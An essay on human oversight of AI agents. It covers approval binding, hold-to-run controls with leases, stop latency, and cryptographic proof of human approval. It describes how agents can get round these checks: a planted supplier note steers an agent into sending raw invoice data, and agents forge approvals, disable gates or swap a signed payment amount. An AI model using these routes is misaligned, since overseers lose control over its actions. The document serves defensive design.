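In Fatmi's design, the hash covers the action, its parameters and its destination, and the expiry date sets the time limit. The record also names the person for whom the agent acts, who may not be the person who approves the action. A firm therefore has to add the approver's identity and some way to prove that the approval came from that person and not from the agent.

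*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that would also bind permissions to a task. Each permission token would be valid only for a particular agent, its declared task and the chain of requests that led to the call. An agent approved to email a customer in one task could not use that approval to email a journalist in another.

Standing permissions loosen these bindings to avoid repeated approval requests. AWS accepts them for routine work if each is revocable and limited to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. It advises against permissions that cover every future operation of one type. For higher-risk operations, it recommends either requiring reviewers to reconfirm the permission at fixed intervals or not offering standing permissions at all.

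Even a perfectly bound approval can mislead if it applies to the text of a command, because the same text can have different effects. Suppose an agent asks to run this:

`rm -rf "$OLD_BACKUPS"/*`

The command `rm` deletes files. `$OLD_BACKUPS` is a variable, which the shell replaces with a folder's location when it runs the command, and the asterisk means everything inside that folder. A reviewer reads the line as "delete everything in the old backups folder" and approves it.

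But an earlier step has failed, and the variable is empty. The shell replaces it with nothing, so the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the computer that the agent has permission to delete. The harness has run exactly the text the reviewer approved, and a hash of that text would match.

To catch this, the harness would have to fill in the variable before showing the request. The reviewer might then read "delete 212,000 files, starting at the top level of the disk" and refuse. The approval should apply to the expanded request, ideally to a fixed list of files, because a folder's contents can change while the reviewer is reading. Fatmi places the hidden side effects of tools outside the scope of Faramesh, so whoever connects the shell to such a system has to do this work.

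### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A harness could have found the danger in the deletion command by examining it more closely, but sometimes it can't detect the danger from the pending action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor.

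The user has allowed the agent to send files and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request violates the user's instruction only because of how the agent made the file. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, unlike a local violation, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself. Binding the approval more tightly wouldn't help, because the harness would send exactly the file the person approved.

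Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem as an attack in which someone combines several legitimate functions to produce an effect that nobody authorised. They propose labelling data by its source so that, when data is about to leave the system, the system can block it, redact it or ask a person.

Hossain and colleagues also track where data came from. Their monitor records each tool call and treats every new file as a descendant of everything the agent read to make it:

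*ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of every input*

The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least". The rule is deliberately cautious, because it counts an input as an ancestor even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

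The approval screen uses the same records. It shows the user's restriction word for word and lists the tool, file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it shows that approval would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the events behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

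To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions. The first design gave only a short description, and the second added the tool's exact arguments. The third added the original restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the consequence screen, presented the same facts as the third in a different arrangement, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the arrangement.

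| Design | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the consequence screen over the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people using the screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero. They also decided about five seconds faster. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that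 a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, and a reviewer who rarely sees one at work may well be less alert. Participants also never saw a false consequence statement. A confident but wrong statement could mislead people more than a plain log would, and the researchers call for a study of whether reviewers would notice the error.

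The monitor worked better as an automatic gate. The researchers ran two agents, each based on a small open model, through 120 simulated attacks. Without the gate, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of these runs. When the gate blocked everything the monitor classed as "violation" or "unknown", they did so in 6 and 7. The number of legitimate tasks completed, out of 120, fell slightly, from 104 to 100 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

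These results depend on good records. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when records were incomplete. Blocking every "unknown" case when records were incomplete also reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Without its memory of accumulated changes, the monitor detected only 16 of the 80 violations, which suggests how little a check of single steps can find. The researchers propose letting the gate handle clear cases and sending unknown ones to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

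### After the approval

A confirmation gate takes a person's input only once, even when the screen and the binding are good. This matters most for actions that take time. If deleting 212,000 files takes ten minutes and the reviewer notices the wrong folder name a second after approving, they cannot use the gate to withdraw approval and stop the deletion. In Faramesh, PERMIT sends the action to execution, and none of the three outcomes stops an action that is already running.

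Some systems therefore add other controls. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's messages. It adds approval queues, buttons that pause, resume or stop each agent, and a buffer that can roll back recent transactions. But the buttons have the same timing problem as any stop button, and the buffer cannot recall an email that a stranger has already read.

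Another option is to split the deletion into batches and ask for approval before each one. With batches of 1,000 files, the reviewer would have to answer 212 requests, which could cause approval fatigue. If a single approval covers the whole job, the reviewer can leave the room after giving it while the harness deletes files unwatched.

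## Hold-to-run controls for software agents

Letting go halfway through the action distinguishes a hold-to-run control from a hold-to-confirm one. The action stops if the control is hold-to-run but continues if it is hold-to-confirm, because the long press has already registered as a single approval. The two can look identical on a screen, and people who build hold-to-confirm controls sometimes describe them in words that fit only hold-to-run controls.

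### Letting go halfway

A software project's design record, *ADR-021*, describes a "live man switch" for a command that deletes everything in the project's database. The developers worried that an agent told to clean up the database would run this command, and a password would not stop the agent, which also has the password. The command therefore requires the user to hold down the Enter key for three seconds while a progress bar fills. The program checks the key every half second and cancels the request if the user lets go early. After three seconds, the user releases Enter, taps Space and types the password to run the deletion.

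The switch is hold-to-confirm rather than hold-to-run, because the user is no longer holding a key when the deletion begins. A user who notices the wrong database name just after typing the password cannot stop the deletion by letting go. The switch does make accidental approval less likely. Holding Enter produces repeated key presses that could answer the next question by mistake, so the program discards them and waits for Space.

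AgentBee is a small hardware key with its own screen. *AI Agents Have Hands. Here Is the Off Switch*, by its maker, Raza Sharif, says that a tap approves a routine action, while deletions, payments and software releases need a deliberate hold. Unplugging the key or losing the connection blocks the action. However, the key is not a dead-man's switch, because each gesture gives one signed approval. In Sharif's example, a script asks for a hold before new code goes into the main version of a project. The script ends once the person has approved, and the upload then proceeds, so unplugging the key at that point would not stop it.

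In AgentBee, holding the button refuses a routine action but approves a destructive one, and tapping does the opposite. Someone who mistakes a deletion for a routine change and holds the button to refuse it will approve it.

OpenAI's watch mode qualifies as a hold-to-run control. *Introducing Operator* (2025) first described it, saying that OpenAI's browser agent Operator required close supervision on email and financial sites. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a user's bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

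The weakness was that the software inferred supervision from an open conversation and recent activity instead of requiring the user to press anything. Those signs usually, but not always, mean that the user is paying attention, just as pressure on the Waterfall train's pedal usually meant that the driver was conscious. If a user fell asleep, the pause also came late, because the software had to wait before counting them as inactive.

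Users could not easily tell whether the control was on. OpenAI's security chief described a similar watch mode for Atlas, the company's web browser, in which the agent would pause if the user moved away from a sensitive tab. The software developer Simon Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. His brief test cannot show whether Atlas failed to classify the sites as sensitive or did not count a change of application as leaving the tab, but either way a user who relied on the pause would have been wrong.

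### What replaced watch mode

OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work, although older text on the page still describes watch mode. OpenAI also planned to discontinue Atlas, with a target date of 9 August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work's remote browser, unlike watch mode, can keep working in the background after the user leaves, and the task pauses only if ChatGPT needs information or confirmation. At launch in July 2026, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task that needed either would stop. OpenAI had replaced supervision on sensitive sites with a ban on using them. One user complained in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent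 performance issues (Plus plan)* that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but could not get past the login page.

For payments, a ban gives more protection than an inattentive supervisor. But ChatGPT Work can also act through connected apps, and the help page describes a confirmation gate for actions that are hard to undo. The ban also may not last. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* lists account login among the browser improvements OpenAI named. If login arrives without watch mode, the agent will again be able to work on sensitive sites, and nobody will have to stay while it does.

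### Four states and a lease

Few researchers have worked on permissions that end when circumstances change. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 72 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory dealt with authority. These works offered ways to grant and check permission, but almost none to revoke it dynamically or let it lapse over time. A designer therefore has to build a hold-to-run control by combining separate mechanisms.

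The agent in the previous section would delete 212,000 files over ten minutes. A hold-to-run control for this job has four states.

| State | The person | The harness |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Holds nothing | Refuses to delete and shows the proposed job |
| Enabled | Presses and holds the control | Accepts a new request to start that job |
| Running | Keeps holding | Checks the permission before every call, then executes the call |
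| Stopped | Has let go | Refuses further calls and shows how far the job got |

In the enabled state, the harness has to avoid the fault that DGUV found in robots, where a waiting command takes effect as soon as someone grips the switch. It can do so by answering every deletion proposed before the grip with "not run". The agent then has to propose the job again while the person is holding the control, and the harness checks that the new proposal matches the one on the screen.

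The harness can detect whether the person is holding the button only through messages from the device. If the permission lasted until a message reported a release, a broken connection would leave it on indefinitely. The control should therefore grant a lease, a permission that expires after a short time unless the device renews it. While the person holds the button, the device might send a renewal every half second, each extending the lease to two seconds from its arrival.

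*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes leases for agents more generally, under which an agent's extra authority ends when the lease expires, the agent releases it or a budget runs out. A held control can use all three. Expiry ends the authority if the connection breaks, release ends it in the ordinary case when the person lets go, and a budget limits an agent that works unusually fast.

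Leases also limit what an agent can do with permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) replayed a fixed set of tasks and counted "capability-steps", one for each step that a permission stayed open after its last use. Two schemes that kept permissions open left an average of 13 capability-steps, while a lease for each step left none. But the experiment assumed perfect knowledge of what each step needed, so zero is the best possible result and the per-step lease it tested is not a deployable design. A person holding a button likewise determines when a permission ends, but the harness still has to limit the permission to the right folder.

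The length of an ordinary lease is a compromise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people to renew permissions too often causes fatigue and encourages them to tick "remember my approval", while asking too rarely leaves stale permissions in force. With a held control, the device renews the lease without prompting the person, so a shorter lease requires no extra decisions.

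How often the harness checks the lease matters as much as how long the lease lasts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow it. Joshi notes that checking for a stop only once per step adds little overhead but can let a tool run after a stop has been issued. If the model asks for twenty deletions in one response, all twenty could run on a single check. Checking before every tool call and every new request to the model prevents this.

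After the user releases the button, pressing it again should not be enough to resume the job. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web agents based on six models in the middle of long tasks by adding to, revising or withdrawing the user's instructions. The agents often continued on stale assumptions, and some gave answers that did not fit the new goal. If someone let go because the agent was deleting files from the wrong folder, the agent may therefore continue in that folder when it resumes. The harness should instead return to idle, show what the agent has deleted and require a new proposal.

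Joshi lists two faults that restart stopped work. In the first, a person clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen after the stop, and the harness runs it. To prevent this, the harness must withdraw every open request as soon as the person lets go of the control. In the second, the harness treats a deliberate stop as a crash and resumes the work at the next start-up. To prevent this, it must record that a person ended the job.

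### How many actions escape

The release delay follows from the lease length *L* and the network delay *d*. In the worst case, the device sends its last renewal an instant before the person lets go. That renewal takes *d* seconds to arrive, and only then does the final lease begin to run. So

*release delay ≤ d + L*

An agent that makes *r* calls a second can therefore still start at most this many:

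*escaped calls ≤ r × (d + L)*

Suppose an agent makes 5 calls a second under a 2-second lease, with a network delay of 0.2 seconds. Up to 5 × 2.2 = 11 calls can still run after the person lets go. If the deletion of 212,000 files were spread evenly over ten minutes, it would take 3,000 calls of about 70 files each, so those 11 calls could delete nearly 800 files.

If the device sends a message as soon as the person releases the button, far fewer calls run after the release. The message reaches the harness after 0.2 seconds, and because the harness checks before every call, only about 5 × 0.2 = 1 call runs in that time. But the message can get lost, most obviously when the connection has failed, so the control also needs the lease as a backup. With both, about one call runs after an ordinary release, and up to 11 if the connection fails.

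A shorter lease would reduce the worst-case stopping delay but cause more false stops. With a renewal every half second, a two-second lease survives the loss of two renewals in a row. A half-second lease might lapse whenever a renewal arrived slightly late, and constant false stops give users a reason to defeat the control. The lease can be shorter over a reliable cable than over a phone's connection on a train.

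Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, derives similar bounds for revoking an agent's credentials and adds one that does not depend on the agent's speed. If the agent must fetch a new credential after every *n* operations, it can perform at most *n* operations after the revocation. Parakhin simulated an agent making 100 calls per unit of time.

| How the permission ends | Bound | Calls after revocation |
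|---|---|---|
| Revocation message, delay of 5 units | rate × delay | 500 |
| Lease of 60 units | rate × lease length | 6,000 |
| Budget of 50 calls | the budget | 50 |

The simulated agent worked at a constant rate, so these results illustrate the formulas but do not independently test them. In the deletion example, a budget of three calls per renewal would reduce the worst case from 11 to about four, with one while the last renewal is in transit and three from the budget it brings. The agent would hardly slow down, because it makes only two or three calls between renewals. As Parakhin acknowledges, a budget limits the number of calls but not their severity. An attacker who controls the agent could still use the remaining three calls to make the three most harmful deletions.

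The rate *r* has to include every agent working on the job. If the first agent hands parts of the deletion to three others that work at the same speed, the bound is four times as high.

Designers can check the bound by experiment. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) triggers a halt after an agent's first or second command and counts how many more commands the agent runs. In one version, the order to halt arrives as text in a command's output, so the agent stops only if the model complies. A test of a hold-to-run control should use an agent that ignores every order to stop, and should take the same count from the service that carries out the deletions.

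### Work that continues after the stop

The formula counts calls that start after the release. A call that has already started can go on doing harm. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded "aborted before completion", but the command ran on and finished its work. This happened in all three trials. The last effect can therefore come later than the last call:

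*time to last effect ≤ d + L + duration of the longest call*

A harness can shorten the final term by killing the command along with any programs it started, or by keeping each call short.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six popular open-source frameworks for building agents and found related faults. Five offered a gate that paused the agent before an action, but in all five a second action running in parallel could take effect during the pause. Some actions also took effect after a framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

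In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models in unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite a pause. The fault did not appear in more realistic customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. The first result is therefore a poor guide to how often everyday users are affected, but an attacker could trigger the fault by planting text that makes the model request actions in parallel. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action with an external effect must pass through. The gate added about a millisecond to each change, and it would be a suitable place to check a lease, provided that the agent cannot bypass it.

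Even a gate cannot recall work it has already passed to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has placed a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees the program exit, but the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can turn the reservation into a completed action. In the paper's tests, cancelling the task or revoking authority at its source did not block such late actions. They were blocked only when the service carrying them out also refused work under the old authority.

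*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses an epoch, a number that increases whenever the agent's authority changes, so that a queued action can be refused after such a change. The harness might approve a trading order under epoch 41 and put it in a queue. If the agent's trading limit falls before the order goes out, the epoch becomes 42 and the order fails its final check. A held control could start a new epoch each time the person releases it. The provider has to support this check, though, and many services that agents use will not. Zhu and Wang report "indeterminate" when a service gives no reliable answer, and the person's screen should show the same word instead of "stopped".

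The harness is one of several places to halt an agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an agent that loses access to one tool may retry or find another, and that stopping the model's servers leaves the surrounding program running with its tool calls already issued. If releasing the control is to stop the agent in all these cases, the signal must reach several companies' systems at once.

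### Actions that cannot be interrupted

The payment of €4,800 from the previous section goes out in one request. Khan calls the moment when the request takes effect the commit point. After that, the tool cannot reverse the action on its own. To prevent the payment, the person holding the control has to release it before the commit point, since even a tenth of a second afterwards is too late. The designer can put more of the work before the commit point or divide the action into parts.

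With staging, the harness fills in the payment, verifies the account number and shows the result while the person holds the control, but doesn't send the final request. It can also wait another ten seconds before sending the money, so a person who notices that the account is wrong can still let go and stop the payment. Just before sending the money, the harness checks again that the person is holding the control.

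Staging does not make a payment interruptible. Like a slow hold-to-confirm, the control only gives the user ten more seconds to notice a mistake before the money goes.

A staged payment under a held control should lapse unless the harness confirms it. Otherwise, staging creates the danger that Zhu and Wang describe, in which a prepared action completes after the person has withdrawn permission. An "undo send" button in an email program is instead a stop button with a delay, because the program sends the message after a few seconds unless the user objects.

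Splitting works well when an action consists of many similar parts. An agent that has to email 2,000 customers can send twenty messages at a time, and a release after the third batch spares the other 1,940 people. The harness could also pay €4,800 in sixteen instalments of €300, so that a release after five would leave €3,300 unpaid, but paying in instalments would annoy the supplier and might multiply the bank's fees. The harness must apply the firm's approval threshold to the whole amount before splitting it.

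Some physical actions can be divided over time instead. The entry buzzer in many apartment buildings keeps the door unlocked only while a resident presses it, so letting go limits how many people get in. A harness can operate a lock in the same way.

### Actions that should not stop halfway

Suppose an agent is converting two million customer records to store each name in two fields instead of one. If the person releases the control after 1.2 million and the agent stops immediately, the old software cannot read the converted records and the new software cannot read the rest.

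With checkpoints, the harness divides the job into batches and acts on a release only at the end of the current one. This lengthens the release delay by the duration of the longest batch, *c*:

*release delay ≤ d + L + c*

With the earlier figures and three-second batches, the worst case becomes 5.2 seconds. Checkpoints help only if the database is usable at each one. In this example, the software would have to read both formats during the conversion, or every checkpoint would leave the customers' records in the same unusable mixture.

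The alternative is rollback, which undoes the unfinished work. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the person lets go of the control before the transaction finishes, the database discards the changes. But undoing 1.2 million changes takes time, and the database has to do it while nobody is holding the control.

A train has the same need, and its deadman device meets it by applying the brakes without the driver's permission. A harness can similarly run a fixed recovery routine after the person releases the control. The developers should write and test this routine in advance. If the agent composed it on the spot, releasing the control would let the agent take new actions when the person was trying to stop it.

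The harness can avoid most of this by converting a copy of the database and switching the software to it when the copy is complete. The original stays in use until then. If the person holding the control releases it before the switch, the business keeps running on its old records, so the old database is the safe state. This method requires extra storage and a way to carry over changes that customers make during the conversion. The switch is quick and indivisible, and the harness can check that the control is still held just before making it.

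*The Law of Stop* quotes the EU's AI Act, which already refers to a stop button or similar procedure that allows a system "to come to a halt in a safe state".

After any stop, the person needs to know which actions took effect. Joshi's harness logs each action before starting it and logs the result afterwards. If a crash leaves an action without a result, the model receives the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The check matters because Khan found that one framework design repeated completed actions when a paused run resumed. If a harness assumed that a payment with no logged result had not been made, it could send the €4,800 twice.

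### A software version of the panic position

A robot's three-position switch can detect a clenched hand, but an ordinary keyboard key is either up or down, so a computer cannot distinguish a clench from a calm hold. A firm could connect a three-position switch to the computer and have the harness treat a hard squeeze as a release.

Without special hardware, the nearest equivalent is for the harness to withdraw permission if it receives any other input, such as a click elsewhere or a keystroke, while the person is holding the control. The first keystroke of Yue's messages to OpenClaw would then have stopped the deletions, regardless of what she wrote. The drawback is that accidentally brushing against the keyboard would also stop the agent.

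How alarmed people behave at a keyboard is an empirical question, and they may not react like a programmer beside a lurching robot arm. Some may freeze with a finger still on the key, which neither version would detect. Hold-to-confirm has a worse problem, because someone who grips AgentBee's button in alarm while a deletion is on its screen could approve the deletion.

### People who cannot hold a control

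*ADR-021* acknowledges that users with motor disabilities may struggle with the live man switch, which must be held for only three seconds. Deleting 212,000 files under a hold-to-run control would take ten minutes of continuous pressure. That would exclude some people and cause others pain of the kind Sydney's train drivers reported from their deadman controls. A tremor could also interrupt the hold repeatedly.

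The project plans to offer voice confirmation, a hardware token, confirmation in a browser and adjustable timing. The first three would work for hold-to-confirm because each produces a single approval, but a person can't release a spoken "yes". A hold-to-run control needs an alternative input that ends when the person stops giving it, such as a foot pedal or a switch beside the head.

For someone who cannot maintain pressure at all, the harness could accept a tap every ten seconds. With a network delay of 0.2 seconds and 5 calls a second, up to 51 calls could still run after the last tap. Slowing the agent to one call a second would reduce this to about ten, roughly what the two-second lease allowed. The deletion would then take 50 minutes instead of ten and require some 300 taps, which is a considerable burden. For someone with a tremor, the harness could ignore gaps shorter than half a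 second, though this would let two or three more calls run after release at the original speed.

Assistive settings can also conflict with a held control. Some operating systems let users lock a mouse button down with a short press, so they can drag objects without holding it. The harness would then register a continuous hold after the user had let go. Users have a good reason for the setting, so the designer should provide another input for the control instead of asking them to turn the setting off.

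## Proving that a person, not the agent, gave the input

When a person presses Enter, the keyboard sends a signal to the operating system, which passes an event to the program on the screen. Other software can create the same event, and the program usually cannot distinguish it from a real key press. Mouse input can be imitated too. Some software holds a mouse button down for disabled users, and an agent that operates the computer can do the same.

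Suspending an agent while it waits for an answer doesn't prove that a person gave the answer. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) point out in *I-HITL* that an agent with shell access could start a small program beforehand that answers the approval request while the model is suspended. An agent that can edit the gate's configuration file could turn the gate off. Phone agents commonly use accessibility services, which let one app read another app's screen and tap its buttons. In tests, agents have given approvals that their owners were supposed to give. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the gate, and often does, but the approval is then only as trustworthy as the sandbox.

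### What a trusted device has to do

Breckenridge and colleagues ask when a service, such as a bank, can be certain that a person approved an action even though the agent has completely taken over that person's computer. They call a protocol "inalienable human-in-the-loop", or I-HITL, if it has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol and the person approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
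- **Approval-binding:** whatever the agent does, the service accepts an approval only if the person received a request for that exact action and approved it.

Each property is easy to achieve without the other. A service that accepts everything is complete, and one that refuses everything never accepts a false approval. Approval-binding requires that, for every action *m* and every proof *π* the agent can produce,

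*Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 implies Approved(m) = 1*

where *vk* is the verification key that the service recorded at enrolment.

If the agent's computer is the only link between the person and the service, no protocol can have both properties. The agent can simulate the person approving the request, so the service receives exactly the messages that a real approval would produce. Completeness requires the service to accept them, even though the real person never saw the request. The proof assumes that the person and the service start with no shared secret. In practice, a password would not help for long, because the person has to type it into the computer that the agent controls.

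The protocol therefore needs a trusted device outside the agent's reach. (A visit to a bank branch could serve the same purpose.) But a trusted device isn't enough unless it also has suitable channels to the person and to the service. On an authentic channel, the agent may read messages but cannot alter or insert any. On a confidential channel, the agent cannot read messages, though it may insert its own. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that an I-HITL protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

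*towards the person: device → person is confidential **or** person → device is authentic*

*towards the service: service → device is confidential **or** device → service is authentic*

A channel that is both authentic and confidential satisfies either alternative.

A device can confirm that a person gave the input by requiring an answer that the agent cannot fake. It can also show a one-time code on a private screen, next to the payment the code belongs to, and the person approves the payment by typing the code into the computer. The agent then learns the code but cannot use it for a different payment, because the device accepts it only for the one shown.

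When the device enrols with the service, it can deliver its public key in a way the agent cannot alter, or the service can send it a secret the agent cannot read. Without one of these protections, the agent can imitate the device during enrolment and register its own key, and the service would then accept whatever the agent signed.

The theorem assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable, the service is honest, and the agent cannot physically touch the device. Under these assumptions, the agent can block an approval by dropping or delaying messages, but it cannot forge one.

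The service also has to enforce the result. A remote bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but files on the agent's own computer have no such protection. To protect them, the firm would have to put them behind a local service that the agent cannot control.

### One payment approved on a phone

Countersign, the prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues built, uses an ordinary phone as the trusted device and relies on public-key signatures. (Kumaresan's *counter-sign* (2026) proposes a different protocol with almost the same name.) The phone holds a private key, and the service holds the matching public key. According to the cryptography blog ImperialViolet, the essential properties are that nobody can compute the private key from the public one or produce a signature without the private key.

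On Android, the user first enrols the phone:

1. The service sends the phone a random challenge.
2. The phone's secure hardware creates a key pair. It will use the private key only after a successful biometric check, such as a fingerprint, and repeats the check for every signature.
3. The phone returns the public key with an attestation, a chain of certificates that leads back to Google. This shows that the key is in secure hardware, that each use requires the user's authentication, and which app created it. A separate verdict from Google covers the app and the operating system.
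4. The service checks this evidence and stores the public key.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent now proposes to pay the supplier €4,800:

1. The bank writes out the payment, including the account and a one-time number, and sends the text to the phone.
2. The Countersign app displays the text. It stops other apps from drawing over the screen and checks that nothing obscures it.
3. The person reads the text and touches the fingerprint sensor.
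4. The phone signs the exact bytes on the display.
5. The bank checks the signature against the stored key and the text, then makes the payment.

If the agent requests €48,000 while showing €4,800 on the computer, the phone displays €48,000. If the agent changes the signed text, or reuses the signature for a later payment with a different one-time number, the bank's check fails.

Countersign still depends on the phone's operating system. The secure hardware can verify that a fingerprint matched but not what was on the screen, so only the app connects the two. On Android, the service requests a new integrity verdict with every approval, but the verdict cannot detect an attacker who took over the core of the operating system after the phone last started. On an iPhone, the gap exists from enrolment. Apple's attestation doesn't cover tampering with the operating system, and the service has to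 rely on the app to report that its signing key requires a biometric check. Android once had a stronger feature, Protected Confirmation, in which a secure part of the processor drew the request and signed what it displayed. Android's developers deprecated it because few apps used it and it was burdensome to maintain.

### Presence, identity and assent

An input can prove that somebody was there (presence), who it was (identity), or that they agreed to this particular action (assent).

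A plain USB button or foot pedal proves none of these to a remote service. It has no signing key, and an agent that controls the computer can imitate its signal. It could still prove presence if the firm connected it to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

A security key, such as a YubiKey, is a small device that produces a cryptographic signature when someone touches it. The private key cannot leave the device, so software elsewhere cannot forge the signature. A touch therefore proves that someone is present, provided that the service requires one. The older U2F standard has a mode, listed as "DontEnforceUserPresence" in Yubico's *Enum U2fAuthenticationType*, in which the device can sign without a touch.

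The signature shows which key someone touched, but not who touched it, so it could have been a colleague. Requiring a PIN limits who could have used the key, although an agent could read a PIN that the person types on the computer. Some keys check a fingerprint instead.

A security key without a screen cannot prove that a person agreed to what it signed, because the computer controls both what the person reads and what the key signs. An agent could display "Pay €4,800" and send the key a request to sign "Pay €48,000". When the person touches the key, the bank receives a valid signature for a payment that the person never saw. Breckenridge and colleagues find that such a key meets the condition towards the service but not the condition towards the person. Dvořák (2024) raised the same issue in the group that writes the web standard for these keys, arguing that authenticators should display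 transactions so that "what you see is what you sign".

Hardware wallets, which people mostly use to protect cryptocurrency, have their own screens and buttons. The Wultra Talisman, a token that banks issue to customers, displays the action and signs only after the user enters a PIN on the token's keypad. Ledger's wallets also have suitable hardware, but they would need a purpose-built app.

A wallet's screen helps only if the wallet displays the action. Ledger's *Security Key* recommends signing in to services such as GitHub with a Ledger wallet as a direct way to keep a human in the loop. But as the page acknowledges, agents can then work within the session the person opened. The sign-in proves only that a person was present at that moment, perhaps hours before the agent deletes anything.

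Phone apps that look similar can offer different protection. An authenticator app that generates six-digit codes never shows the action, and each code works for any action until it expires. Duo Mobile, which sends approval requests to a phone, can show the action and require a fingerprint. However, it gives the service no evidence that the key belongs to a genuine app, and an agent that reads the activation code on the computer could enrol its own key. A service that trusted Duo to check these things would be better protected, but it could not verify the checks itself.

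| Device | Presence | Identity | Assent to this action | Serves an honest user | Serves against a user who delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain USB button | No | No | No | No | No |
| Security key without a screen | Yes, if the service requires a touch | Only with a fingerprint or a well-guarded PIN | No | No | No |
| Hardware wallet, key the user can copy | Yes | Whoever can unlock it | Yes | Yes | No |
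| Hardware wallet, key locked inside | Yes | Whoever can unlock it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone with Countersign | Yes | Someone whose biometric the phone accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns for presence, identity and assent hold only if the user is honest. Identity also depends on enrolment. If a payment needs the finance director's approval, the bank must establish at enrolment that the device is hers. Breckenridge and colleagues treat enrolment as a separate problem, and note that only a biometric check on every approval would stop her from lending the device to someone else.

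A separate device may not always be necessary. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that sends approvals to a passkey on the user's phone. In their experiments, the phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a confirmation is trustworthy only if the agent cannot reach it, and Breckenridge and colleagues allow for secure hardware inside the computer. The phone should matter more when the agent might take over the operating system.

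### What YubiKey 5.8 adds

Yubico (2026) announced YubiKey 5.8 on 21 July as a step from secure logins to verifiable actions, including approvals of what AI agents do. According to an article republished by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, a touch now proves that a person "consciously authorized that specific action", but Yubico's technical documents support a narrower claim.

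The main addition for approvals is previewSign. A security key normally signs data inside a wrapper that includes a record of whether the user was present. With previewSign, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives, so the signature can go on a contract, a software release or a payment record. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, each signature takes one touch, and the software on the computer typically hashes the message and sends only the hash to the key. The swap from €4,800 to €48,000 would therefore still work. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* also lists support for web payments as a new feature, but there too the browser or operating system displays the prompt.

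Without the wrapper, the signature also does not record the touch. Yubico's *Class PreviewSignExtension* shows that the software sets the rules on touch and user verification when it creates each signing key. Lundberg's *Add "sign" extension* (2024) proposed the function partly for security keys that sign "possibly unattended". A service that needs proof of presence therefore has to check the rules when it registers the key, presumably through the attestation that Yubico's *Class PreviewSignGeneratedKey* describes.

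Yubico warns developers not to use the function in production, says it will change, and directs them to an older smart-card function for production signing. Yubico's *Beyond the login* suggests requiring a touch before an agent changes the structure of a production database, but presents this as something developers could build with the preview.

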